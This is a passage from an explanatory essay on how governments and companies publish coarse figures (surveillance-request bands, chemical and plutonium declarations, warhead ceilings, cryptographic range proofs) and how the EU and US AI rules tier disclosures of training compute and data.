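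He also said the figures showed that the government had collected data on "thousands of Americans". The ranges don't give anyone's nationality, and they include demands under Section 702 of FISA, which can target only foreigners abroad. His claim may still have been true, since surveillance of foreigners also collects their correspondence with Americans.

*US government requests for social media user data are soaring* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in The Star in April, reported figures from Proton, a company that sells private e-mail. Proton found that Apple, Google and Meta had shared data from 3.5 million accounts with the US government over a decade, or 6.7 million with FISA requests included. Proton probably added the half-yearly figures together, because the difference of 3.2 million is far larger than the figures for any single half-year.

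Google's content figures for the twenty half-years from 2014 to 2023 add up to about 1.25 million accounts, but an account under surveillance in several half-years is counted in each of them. The number of different accounts could be as low as 118,000, if the same accounts stayed under surveillance and the government only added new ones, or as high as the full 1.25 million, if every half-year brought an entirely new set. The ranges can't narrow this down further, even though each is accurate to within a few percent.

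The Daily Caller News Foundation cited the same research for a claim that FISA content "requests" had risen by 649 percent at Google between 2014 and 2024 and by 443 percent at Apple between 2018 and 2024. But the number of requests at Google had fallen by 2023, from at least 500 per half-year to at most 499. The Apple percentage matches the rise in accounts, from 14,000–14,499 in late 2018 to 76,000–76,499 in late 2024. The percentages were therefore probably correct for accounts, not requests. The mistake suggests that people treated the bottom of each band as an exact count and then confused accounts with requests.

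### Comparison with the national totals

ODNI's exact national totals for NSLs make the companies' ranges more useful. Google and Apple together received at most 2,996 of the 11,158 letters that the FBI issued in 2023, so at least 8,162, or 73 percent, went to other companies.

Company and government figures for FISA are much harder to match. Apple alone reported 500–999 content requests for the first half of 2025. Even the low end of that range is nearly twice the 254 applications that the Justice Department filed in the whole year, so Apple's figure must include more than the individual court orders sought in those applications. It probably includes demands under Section 702, where the court approves the program once a year and the government then chooses the targets.

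Apple's 75,500 accounts can hardly belong to the 500 to 999 people whom the government targeted for electronic surveillance that year, so most of the accounts almost certainly fall under Section 702. No single range shows this, and Apple's report doesn't separate Section 702 from other content demands, so readers can work it out only by combining sources. The government predicts this kind of inference in its mosaic argument, although here it mainly helps the public understand who the targets are.

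The number of Section 702 targets nationwide would be the best total to compare with the content figures. My Privacy Blog, an anonymous and weak source, puts it at nearly 350,000. The most recent ranges in the table above add up to at least 373,000 accounts at just four companies, though they cover different periods. If the blog's number is about right, there are more targeted accounts than targets, which fits Microsoft's warning that the number of accounts overstates the number of people.

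Non-content figures differ widely between companies. For the first half of 2025, Apple reported 62,500–62,999 accounts affected by FISA non-content requests, while Microsoft reported 0–499. ODNI counted one pen register order, with one target, nationwide that year. Microsoft's category covers orders that seek only non-content, while Apple's definition doesn't include the word "only". The two companies may therefore be sorting similar demands into different categories. If so, the gap is weak evidence of which company the government watches more.

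### The British version

The United Kingdom adopted a similar rule in 2018, the Investigatory Powers (Disclosure of Statistical Information) Regulations. Microsoft and Apple both say it requires ranges of 500 and a six-month delay, the same as the American structure they use. Microsoft says it may report only the total number of requests and the number of accounts specified in them.

In the first half of 2025, Microsoft received 500–999 British orders for content under Britain's data-sharing agreement with the United States. These orders affected 500–999 accounts, an average of between 0.5 and 2 accounts per order. By the same calculation, Microsoft's American content orders covered an average of at least 67 accounts each. Although both sets of figures use bands of the same width, the British figures describe something much closer to individual warrants.

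### Whether the reports have done harm

When the first figures came out in February 2014, a spokesman for the Director of National Intelligence declined to comment on them. He pointed to an official statement that the settlement would let companies disclose "more information than ever before", according to Liedtke. An example of an adversary who had already reacted to the wider ranges would later have helped the government's case against Twitter, but the judges quoted no such example from the government's public evidence.

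The lack of public examples of harm is weak evidence that the reports are harmless. An official who named a service that a terrorist had abandoned would confirm that the government had been watching it, so any real example would probably be in the secret declarations. The government may also be unable to recognize the harm, since a target who closes an account seldom explains why. And officials who agreed to the ranges have little reason to announce that the ranges were a mistake.

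Governments' decisions are somewhat better evidence. Congress narrowed the bands for separate categories from 1,000 to 500 after more than a year of published reports, and it kept those widths when it amended the section in 2018. Britain chose the same width and delay that year. These decisions would make little sense if officials had seen serious damage from the American reports.

The government has also kept finding targets at the companies that publish the largest numbers. If many targets had left Google because of its published ranges, Google's figures would probably not have grown eightfold. But a few careful adversaries, the ones officials worry about most, could have left without visibly changing a total that large. The reports also provide no evidence about the case that worried officials in 2013, a small service that has just received its first order, because the lowest band doesn't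 show whether a service has received any orders.

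## Ranges, rounding and ceilings in arms control

Outsiders can't check the range a company reports for surveillance, and the companies themselves found the known errors. Governments face the same problem in arms control. Each wants proof that the others are keeping their promises but would rather not reveal much about its own factories and weapons. Governments have used ranges, rounded figures and ceilings, and some agreements let inspectors see more than the public does.

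### Tonnage ranges for chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but allows industry to make some of the same substances in bulk. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The treaty lists it in Schedule 3, which covers chemicals with large civilian uses.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, a state must declare every site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. The state gives the site's name, owner and address, and reports the amount of each chemical as one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, or above 100,000.

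The two ranges between 1,000 and 100,000 tonnes are order-of-magnitude bands. The edge at 200 tonnes matches the legal threshold above which sites are open to routine inspection. The range for a plant that makes a single Schedule 3 chemical therefore shows whether inspectors may visit it. The surveillance bands don't match a legal threshold in this way, since a company's duties don't change when it passes 500 demands.

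The ranges go to the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Other member states can ask for a list of the sites and the chemicals made there, but the treaty leaves the tonnage ranges off that list. The public gets even less, because the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the organization to publish only general information about how the treaty is working, unless the state concerned agrees to more.

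Inspectors can do little to check the tonnage. They check that the site is consistent with its declaration and, in particular, that it makes no Schedule 1 chemicals, the group that includes nerve agents such as sarin. They must give five days' notice, may normally stay no more than 24 hours, and can see the plant's records only if the state agrees. They could probably tell from the equipment that a plant declared at 200 to 1,000 tonnes was not making 50,000, but they couldn't tell whether it had made 900 or 1,100. They also visit few sites. A state with 1,000 plants covered by this regime and a similar one for other chemical plants would receive at most 20 inspections a year under the two combined.

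For the more dangerous chemicals in Schedule 2, the Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare the total amount that each site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, with no ranges. Inspectors must check that production matches the declaration. They can stay for 96 hours, and the state must provide records as appropriate. The treaty therefore requires precise figures where diversion would be most dangerous, and gives inspectors the access they need to check them.

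States also declare national totals for each Schedule 3 chemical, which lets OPCW staff narrow the site ranges by subtraction. Suppose a country has two phosgene plants, one declared at 200 to 1,000 tonnes and the other at 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and a national total of 1,450 tonnes. If nobody else there makes phosgene, the smaller plant made at most 450 tonnes and the larger at most 1,250. If a country has only one plant, the national total is that plant's exact figure.

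### Rounded figures for plutonium

In 1997, nine countries with civil nuclear programs, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Japan, adopted common guidelines for managing plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites worldwide, circulated them as document INFCIRC/549. The guidelines cover civil plutonium that has been separated from spent reactor fuel and not used in a reactor since, and that can be made into either new fuel or a bomb.

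According to the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1998), each government agreed to publish its plutonium holdings once a year, rounded to the nearest 100 kg, and to report any quantity below 50 kg "as such". For plutonium still inside spent fuel, which is much harder to use in a weapon, it rounds to the nearest 1,000 kg and reports any quantity below 500 kg "as such".

A government with a small holding therefore doesn't round it down to zero. In its declaration for the end of 2024, Belgium described its holdings in some categories as "not zero, but less than 50 kg", according to *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent nuclear experts. The surveillance rules, by contrast, would have put Belgium in a band that included zero.

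In August 2026 Japan's Cabinet Office, in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), published both the rounded declaration for the end of 2025 and its own figures in kilograms:

| Plutonium held in Japan | Rounded declaration | Detailed figure |
|---|---|---|
| In store at reprocessing plants | 3.8 tonnes | 3,781 kg |
| In fuel production | 3.3 tonnes | 3,267 kg |
| In finished fuel | 2.8 tonnes | 2,751 kg |
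| Elsewhere | 0.1 tonnes | 113 kg |
| Total | 9.9 tonnes | 9,911 kg |

The four rounded entries add up to 10.0 tonnes, 89 kg more than the real total. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one nuclear weapon, so the rounding error is enough for about 11. The public declaration shows the scale of Japan's stockpile, but nobody could use it to detect a theft.

Japan's rounded entry for plutonium at its reprocessing plants was 3.8 tonnes in both 2024 and 2025. IAEA inspectors use much finer accounts. Japan's detailed figures list 3.2 kg as "unaccounted for" at those plants in 2025, meaning that the measured amount was that much less than the recorded amount. Measurement error or plutonium sticking to equipment can cause such a gap. All of Japan's nuclear material is under IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections, and the agency concluded in June 2026 that all of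 it had remained in peaceful use.

The rounding hides little in Japan's case because Japan voluntarily publishes the detailed figures. However, Matsukubo complains in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory* that since about the end of 2022 the government has combined the holdings of the country's two main plutonium operators. The figures are still in kilograms, but they no longer show how much each operator holds.

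Detailed figures from one country can also narrow another's rounded figure. Britain declared that 24.1 tonnes of the plutonium on its territory at the end of 2024 belonged to foreign owners. Japan reported owning 21.713 tonnes of that, and IPFM puts Italy's share at 1.58 tonnes, which leaves about 0.8 tonnes for everyone else. Germany doesn't report the plutonium it owns abroad, but a reader can conclude that it has no more than about 0.8 tonnes in Britain.

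Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives a total of 140.9 tonnes in its one-page declaration, *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom*, the same as the year before. The IAEA receives far more detail. According to ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*, the regulator sent the agency more than a thousand reports that year, with about 500,000 lines of data on civil nuclear material of all kinds. The agency carried out 31 inspections at four British facilities. Even these detailed reports don't always match the records at British sites. ONR attributes the differences to different reporting rules and is still helping the agency understand them.

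IPFM counted about 379 tonnes of declared civil plutonium at the end of 2024, of which only about 146 tonnes was under IAEA or European safeguards. For the rest, outsiders depend on governments' promises not to use it for military purposes. The guidelines exclude plutonium that a government still wants for defence. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) estimates that about 140 tonnes of plutonium worldwide is in weapons or available for them.

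Governments also aren't forced to keep publishing. China declared 40.9 kg for the end of 2016 and, as of March 2026, had submitted nothing for the eight years after that.

### Ceilings on warheads

Britain has published ceilings for its nuclear warheads. In 2010 it said it would lower the limit from 225 warheads to 180 by the mid-2020s. Its *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* abandoned that plan and raised the limit to "no more than 260", citing new threats and other states' growing arsenals.

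In 2021 Britain also stopped publishing more detailed limits. RUSI's *Going Ballistic* lists the old limits as 120 operational warheads in all, and up to 40 warheads and 8 missiles on each submarine. Readers could infer from these that Britain kept enough warheads ready to fully arm three of its four submarines. Britain now publishes only the ceiling on its whole stockpile.

Britain raised the ceiling on its nuclear warheads from 225 to 260. The British disarmament ambassador, Liddle, stressed in *The Integrated Review and Disarmament* (2021) that 260 was neither a target nor the actual number of warheads, so outsiders couldn't tell from the change whether Britain had built any new ones.

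Ceilings are also harder to subtract than bands. Under the old limits, Britain had at most 225 warheads, of which at most 120 were operational. Taking 120 from 225 gives 105, but the actual reserve could have been smaller or larger. It would have been 100 if Britain had 200 warheads with 100 operational, and 165 if it had 225 with 60 operational. Readers could work out a minimum number of national security accounts from Microsoft's combined total in 2013 only because the total was given as a band with a lower edge.

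The government argued that "deliberate ambiguity" about operational and deployed weapons would complicate a potential attacker's calculations and make a first strike less tempting. This is plausible, since an attacker planning to destroy the force would want to know how many missiles could survive. But the government gave no example of anyone exploiting the old figures, so the public has little evidence of harm, as in the Twitter case.

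France has gone further by ending disclosure of its warhead numbers. On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron said, "We will no longer communicate on the figures of our nuclear arsenal", as Flatoff (2026) reported in *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*. He also ordered an increase in the arsenal without saying how large it would be. It was the first increase since at least 1992, according to Daily Sabah's *France to boost nuclear arsenal for first time in decades* (2026). France had publicly kept its arsenal below 300 warheads, a fairly informative ceiling given the estimate of about 290 in Chatham House's *Macron's nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026).

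Britain and France both cut back what they published when they decided that they might need, or did need, more weapons, which is also when other countries would most have wanted the figures. A government that publishes a ceiling voluntarily can stop whenever the number becomes awkward, and no treaty gives outside inspectors the right to count British or French warheads.

### Precise figures for a trusted checker

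The plutonium declarations differ from the surveillance reports mainly in who can check them:

| | Coarse figure | Who sees it | What an outside checker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 3 chemicals | Five tonnage ranges | OPCW staff | National totals and short visits to larger sites |
| Civil plutonium | Rounded to 100 kg | The public | Detailed accounts and inspections, where safeguards apply |
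| British warheads | No more than 260 | The public | Nothing |
| French warheads | Below 300, until 2026 | The public | Nothing |
| US surveillance demands | Bands of 100 to 1,000 | The public | No routine audit |

If inspectors have checked Japan's accounts to the kilogram, the public can rely on a figure rounded to 100 kg without seeing those accounts. The rounded figure only has to be useful to citizens and foreign governments, because the inspectors look for missing material. A surveillance range, by contrast, is the public's only information about the demands a company receives. It is also the public's only way to spot a mistake, and it works badly for that purpose.

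Such a pairing depends on finding a checker both sides trust. The British and French governments don't let outsiders count their warheads, and a state with a more secret program might be even less willing.

### Proving a range without showing the number

Cryptography can replace part of what a checker does. A publisher can commit to a secret number, so that the number can't be changed later, and then prove that it lies inside a band without revealing it.

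The publisher fixes the number without revealing it by making a cryptographic commitment. The simplest kind uses a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work back from the code to the text or find two texts that give the same code. But if the secret number were 340 and the publisher printed the code for "340" alone, anyone could quickly find the match by trying every number from 0 to 499. The publisher therefore adds a long random number to the text before computing the code. When the publisher later reveals both numbers, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the secret number hasn't been changed.

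A commitment based on arithmetic makes it easier to prove something about a number that stays secret. In a toy version, the secret number is 5 and the band is 0–7. The publisher picks a random number r, calculates 2^5 × 3^r, divides by 23 and publishes the remainder. If r is 4, the product is 32 × 81 = 2,592 and the remainder is 16.

A reader learns nothing about the 5 from the 16, because other secret numbers can also produce 16, such as 6 with r = 8. In this toy version, the publisher could cheat by finding that second pair and claiming its number had been 6. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows how to find a second pair in a practical amount of time.

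To prove that the number is between 0 and 7, the publisher splits it into binary digits (5 = 4 + 0 + 1) and commits to each digit separately:

| Place | Secret digit | Random number | Calculation | Published remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fours | 1 | 3 | 2^1 × 3^3 = 54 | 8 |
| Twos | 0 | 1 | 2^0 × 3^1 = 3 | 3 |
| Ones | 1 | 1 | 2^1 × 3^1 = 6 | 6 |

Readers see only the last column. They calculate 8^4 × 3^2 × 6 = 221,184, divide by 23 and get a remainder of 16, the same as the original commitment. Multiplying commitments adds the numbers inside them, so this confirms that the three digits make up the committed number. (The publisher chose the random numbers so that they would add up correctly too.)

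The publisher must still prove that each digit is 0 or 1, because a 3 in the fours place would put the total above 7. A commitment to 0 is a power of 3, and a commitment to 1 is twice a power of 3. The publisher must therefore show that it knows the exponent for one of these two cases, without revealing which.

To test this, a reader sends a random challenge, which the publisher splits into two parts, one for each case. The publisher can fake an answer for one case by choosing that part in advance. The reader's challenge then determines the other part, which the publisher can answer only if it knows the power. The real and fake answers look the same. If all three digits pass, the committed number can't exceed 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

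A zero-knowledge range proof convinces the reader that a number is in the band and reveals nothing else about it. The publisher can replace the reader's challenge with a hash of its own earlier messages and then post the whole proof for anyone to check.

The method works for other bands too. To show that 340 lies in 300–399, the publisher proves that 340 − 300 and 399 − 340 each fit into seven binary digits, which means neither is negative. For a ceiling, the publisher proves that neither the number nor the limit minus the number is negative.

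*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a system for tracking warheads that combines commitments with compact zero-knowledge proofs. A state could use it to show that it was obeying treaty limits without revealing sensitive data about its warheads.

### Declarations in escrow

A range proof can keep the exact number secret forever. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) proposes releasing a declaration in stages when inspectors will eventually need the details.

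The proposal's main example is North Korea. The United States wants a complete list of the country's nuclear sites and weapons at the start of any disarmament process. For North Korea, such a list would be a set of targets if the talks collapsed. North Korea would instead write the full declaration at the start but publish only a commitment to it, a code short enough to fit on a piece of paper. It would then reveal one site at a time, before each inspection.

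Philippe and colleagues lay a grid of 151,200 points over North Korea, each with its own commitment. They expect only about 100 to 200 sites, so most of the commitments would be for empty points. A computer hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and so on until a single code remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To show that a site was in the original declaration, North Korea would reveal the site's entry and the 18 neighboring codes needed to recalculate the final code, without revealing anything about other sites.

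Each entry can have several layers, so North Korea could first reveal a site's type and location, and only later the number of warheads and the amount of plutonium there. Each entry also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it.

Points with no declared site have commitments too, so the United States could name a suspicious location and North Korea could prove whether it had declared a site there. If it had, the inspection could wait; otherwise, inspectors would have to visit to confirm that there was no banned activity. Philippe and colleagues argue that this risk of exposure gives North Korea a reason to declare everything at the start.

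The scheme depends on the hash function staying secure for as long as the secrets matter, which could be decades. Researchers have already broken the binding property of one widely used function, SHA-1, by producing two different documents with the same code. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, so that the commitment stays binding if at least one of them remains secure.

Glaser and Philippe (2017) applied escrow to warhead inventories in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*. They expected that confirming upper limits on warheads would become a central task if future treaties capped total arsenals.

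### Checking the number against the world

A range proof applies only to the number a state has committed to, which may be false. A state with 340 warheads could commit to 240 and give a valid proof that its number was no more than 260. Checking whether the committed number is true still requires counting warheads, weighing plutonium or auditing records.

If an inspector may see the exact figure, the range proof adds little, because the inspector can confirm that the figure falls in the published band. The commitment is more useful because it prevents a state from giving different figures to different inspectors or changing an old figure before an audit. A state that won't admit inspectors today could publish a commitment with its band every year and let inspectors open the commitments later, though some of the physical evidence may be gone by then.

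Random checks can test a declaration without revealing all of it. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes how a state could show it was keeping to a self-imposed limit on missiles in silos. The state would make a cryptographically protected declaration, and a public source of random numbers would be used to pick silos. Satellites would photograph the ones that the state opened to show they were empty.

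In an invented example, a state declares 40 silos empty but has hidden missiles in 10 of them. A random draw of 5 silos has a 78 percent chance of including at least one with a hidden missile, and a draw of 10 has a 96 percent chance. The commitment matters because the state has to say which silos are empty before it knows which ones it must open.

Sampling the declared silos can't reveal a missile somewhere else. North Korea could likewise leave a secret site out of its declaration and still pass every inspection of the declared sites. Under the escrow scheme, inspectors would find that site only if someone suspected the location and asked about it.

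## Ranges and tiers in AI disclosure today

The European Union's AI rules resemble arms inspections, in which inspectors often see exact figures while the public sees rounded ones. The EU regulator can ask for fairly precise numbers about a model, national authorities and business customers get wider ranges, and the public gets very little. American state laws require less disclosure. Both sets of rules start from a threshold, which is the coarsest possible disclosure because it shows only whether a figure is above or below a set value.

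### Thresholds for training compute

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, which it calls models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, according to the text in the European Commission's *Article 51* as of 27 July 2026. The Commission also uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the higher threshold as under review.

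Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training ends. The Commission must publish a current list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. It has been cautious about naming models in other contexts. In September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, it would not say which model versions were available in the EU, as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

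Companies sometimes hint at whether they have a model above the threshold. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code, and that chapter is relevant only to providers of the most advanced models. A company that neither had nor planned such a model would have little reason to sign that chapter alone.

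California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act set the line ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires developers to publish how much compute they used. In California, a developer that releases a model above the line must publish a report about it, covering matters such as its intended uses. The report can show that a model is above the line, but companies publish similar documents for smaller models, so readers can be sure only if the company states that the law applied.

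Together, these thresholds form rough bands. If a model is classed as having systemic risk under European law but falls below the Californian threshold, its training probably took between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. No law requires anyone to publish this order-of-magnitude band. The inference can fail because the Commission may designate a model below 10^25 on other grounds, and a company above that threshold may persuade it that a model poses no systemic risk. The top band also has no upper limit, so it does not distinguish a model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP from one trained with a hundred times as much.

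### The EU's documentation form

The transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a form for reporting much more than a threshold. The precision of the figures depends on who receives them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gets the most precise figures. National authorities in the member states and downstream firms, which build products on somebody else's model, get coarser ones.

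The table also includes the one figure that companies must publish, which comes from a separate template. A parameter is an adjustable number inside a model, and inference means running the model after training.

| Quantity | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Two significant figures | One of eight ranges | The same range | Nothing |
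| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing | One of three ranges |
| Training time | Days and chip-days, to one significant figure | One of four ranges | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing | Nothing |
| Compute for a sample inference task | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing | Nothing |

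(The significant figures are minimums.)

The eight parameter ranges are 1–500 million, 500 million–5 billion, 5–15 billion, 15–50 billion, 50–100 billion, 100–500 billion, 500 billion–1 trillion, and more than 1 trillion. Their widths follow no single rule; for example, the upper limit of the 500 million–5 billion range is ten times its lower limit, while that of the 50–100 billion range is only twice its lower limit. The last range has no upper limit, so it is least informative about the largest models. The four ranges for training time are less than one month, 1–3 months, 3–6 months, and more than 6 months.

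Downstream firms receive their figures routinely. The AI Office must request the figures it wants, state a legal basis and ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities must make their requests through the AI Office. All of them must keep what they receive confidential. Companies that sign the code are "encouraged to consider" publishing the information, but they don't have to.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules, and asked extra questions of companies whose models have systemic risk. The Office can also demand access to a model and test it, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's description.

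#### An ambiguous order of magnitude

The form asks companies to give national authorities their training compute "up to its order of magnitude", with 10^24 as the example, but gives no rounding rule. A company that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP could drop the leading digit and write 10^24, or round to the nearest power of ten and write 10^25. An authority that reads 10^25 can't tell whether the model is above the systemic-risk threshold or slightly below it. A band with stated limits, such as 10^24 to 10^25, would avoid the problem.

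#### Working back to the precise figures

The form gives national authorities only a rough figure for compute, but precise figures for other quantities that depend on compute. Energy is the simplest example. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained a model with 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or roughly 0.8 to 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP per megawatt-hour. If another company reported 20,000 megawatt-hours to a national authority, its training compute at AI21's rate would be between 1.6 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, but even if they did three times as much, the compute would be at most 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Either way, the authority could infer a narrower range than the official one of 10^25 to 10^26.

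The inference figure may reveal even more. Generating one token, which is a word or part of a word, takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses. If a model needs 4.0 × 10^16 operations to generate 100,000 tokens, it uses about 200 billion parameters at a time:

4.0 × 10^16 ÷ (2 × 100,000) = 2 × 10^11

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The authority also knows the amount of training data to one significant figure, for example 3 × 10^13 tokens, so it can multiply:

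6 × 2 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13 = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Allowing for rounding in the data figure, the answer is between 3.0 and 4.2 × 10^25. The calculation relies on rules of thumb that miss much of the computation in later stages of training, when a model practices tasks and learns from the results. Still, a national authority could usually narrow the figure to much less than an order of magnitude. Whoever designed the ranges for compute and parameters apparently didn't check them against the other fields.

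The AI Office can work out how many chips a company used to train a model, although the form has no question about it. The form's examples are 90 days of training, 400,000 days of work on Nvidia A100 chips and 200,000 on Nvidia H100s. If one company reported all three figures, and both types of chip ran throughout, it used about 4,400 A100s and 2,200 H100s. Because of rounding, the number of A100s could be between 3,700 and 5,300. These are only the chips used for one model, so they give a minimum for how many the company has.

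Two significant figures can also suggest more accuracy than the numbers have. The form accepts estimates as well as measurements, and each company describes its own method because the EU hasn't set a common one. If one company counts only the electricity its chips use and another includes cooling, their figures won't be comparable. In February 2026 the Commission lowered the priority of its planned method for estimating energy use, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.

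### What Europe makes companies publish

The public gets a summary of each model's training data, which the AI Act requires whether or not a company has signed the code. The template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) offers three sizes for each type of material:

| Material | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
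| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio or video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

The middle range for text covers a factor of 10,000. The Commission calls the ranges "very broad" and explains that it had to balance the public's interest against trade secrets. It also leaves out the exact mix of sources. A company may instead give an approximate size for text in another unit, and it may leave out data that keeps changing.

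These ranges are so wide that they reveal little even when combined with others. Suppose a downstream firm knows that a model has 100–500 billion parameters and reads in the public summary that its makers trained it on over 10 trillion tokens of text. If the model uses all its parameters for every token, training took at least 6 × 10^24 FLOP. But many models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, and for those models this minimum is too high. The firm can't calculate a maximum because the range for text has no upper limit.

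The larger problem so far has been getting companies to fill in the template properly. Five days after enforcement began on 2 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AIAL, 2026). The lab graded 38 of the 39 summaries it found and judged that about 20 more were missing. Most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Companies are supposed to list the most heavily used websites in the template, but none had listed the specific sites it collected data from.

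Some companies also made their summaries vaguer by covering several models in one document. Google published one summary for a whole model family, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones that often showed important differences between models in the same family. AIAL found a summary for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol, and couldn't tell why. AIAL's grades are its own judgment, and the law may allow one summary to cover several versions. But the missing website lists are a clear gap, because the template explicitly calls for them.

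### What companies disclose voluntarily

Companies don't have to publish their training compute, so the best record of what they choose to reveal is an index compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, scored ten companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. A company could earn the point for compute by reporting the amount to one significant figure, such as 5 × 10^25 FLOP. This is coarse but much more precise than an order of magnitude. The range is widest when the leading digit is small, and even then the highest possible value is about 1.7 times the lowest.

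Few companies met even that standard. The average score on questions about computing resources was 17 percent in 2023. Meta and Stability AI, which let anyone download their models, did best at 57 percent, while Anthropic, AI21, Inflection and Amazon scored zero. OpenAI had written in its GPT-4 technical report that it would give no details of the model's size, hardware or training compute.

The average transparency score across all topics rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). Scores rose in 2024 when the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and several disclosed their compute for the first time. The questions and the companies changed between editions, which may explain part of the later fall, but Meta's score halved and Mistral's fell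 by more than two thirds. Training compute was among the topics companies were most secretive about. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 index, only IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, disclosed the compute for their final training run.

AI21 is the clearest case of a company becoming less transparent. It disclosed its compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of them in 2025. Wan and colleagues don't expect market pressure to improve disclosure on many of these topics.

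A range can express uncertainty or hide a known number. AI21's 2024 figures put its emissions at 2 to 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The top of that range is 150 times the bottom, although the range for the energy use behind it was fairly narrow. Dividing emissions by energy use gives about 4 to 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, from almost carbon-free electricity to something like a gas-fired power station. The range probably reflects uncertainty about where the electricity came from. A company that reports receiving 0–499 surveillance orders, by contrast, knows the exact number and is hiding it. Readers need to know which kind of range they are looking at, because only the second kind can be checked against an exact figure.

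### How well outsiders can estimate compute

When a company doesn't publish how much compute it used to train a model, other people estimate it. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, uses three main methods. If it knows the number of parameters and the amount of training data, it multiplies the two together and then by six, as in the example above. If it knows the hardware used, it multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the maximum speed of each chip and the share of that speed the company probably achieved. For example, 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running for 90 days at 40 percent of full speed, would do about 6 × 10^25 operations. If neither method is possible, Epoch compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows.

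Epoch has graded its estimates by how far off they might be:

| Epoch's label | Possible error, either way | Highest possible value ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | 9 |
| Likely | Factor of 10 | 100 |
| Speculative | Factor of 30 | 900 |

An estimate that Epoch calls "confident" is therefore about as wide as an order-of-magnitude band. If Epoch's estimate is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure should be between 1 and 9 × 10^25, and an official band of 10^25 to 10^26 would only confirm the estimate. If the estimate is only "speculative", the same band would narrow the possible range from a factor of 900 to a factor of 10.

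These errors apply to companies that sell their models, publish test scores and often reveal something about their hardware. If a developer kept all of that secret, Epoch would have less data for each of its methods.

### Capability tiers

AI companies have been more willing to publish what their models can do than what went into building them. Anthropic and OpenAI both sort models into capability tiers and set stricter safeguards for the higher tiers.

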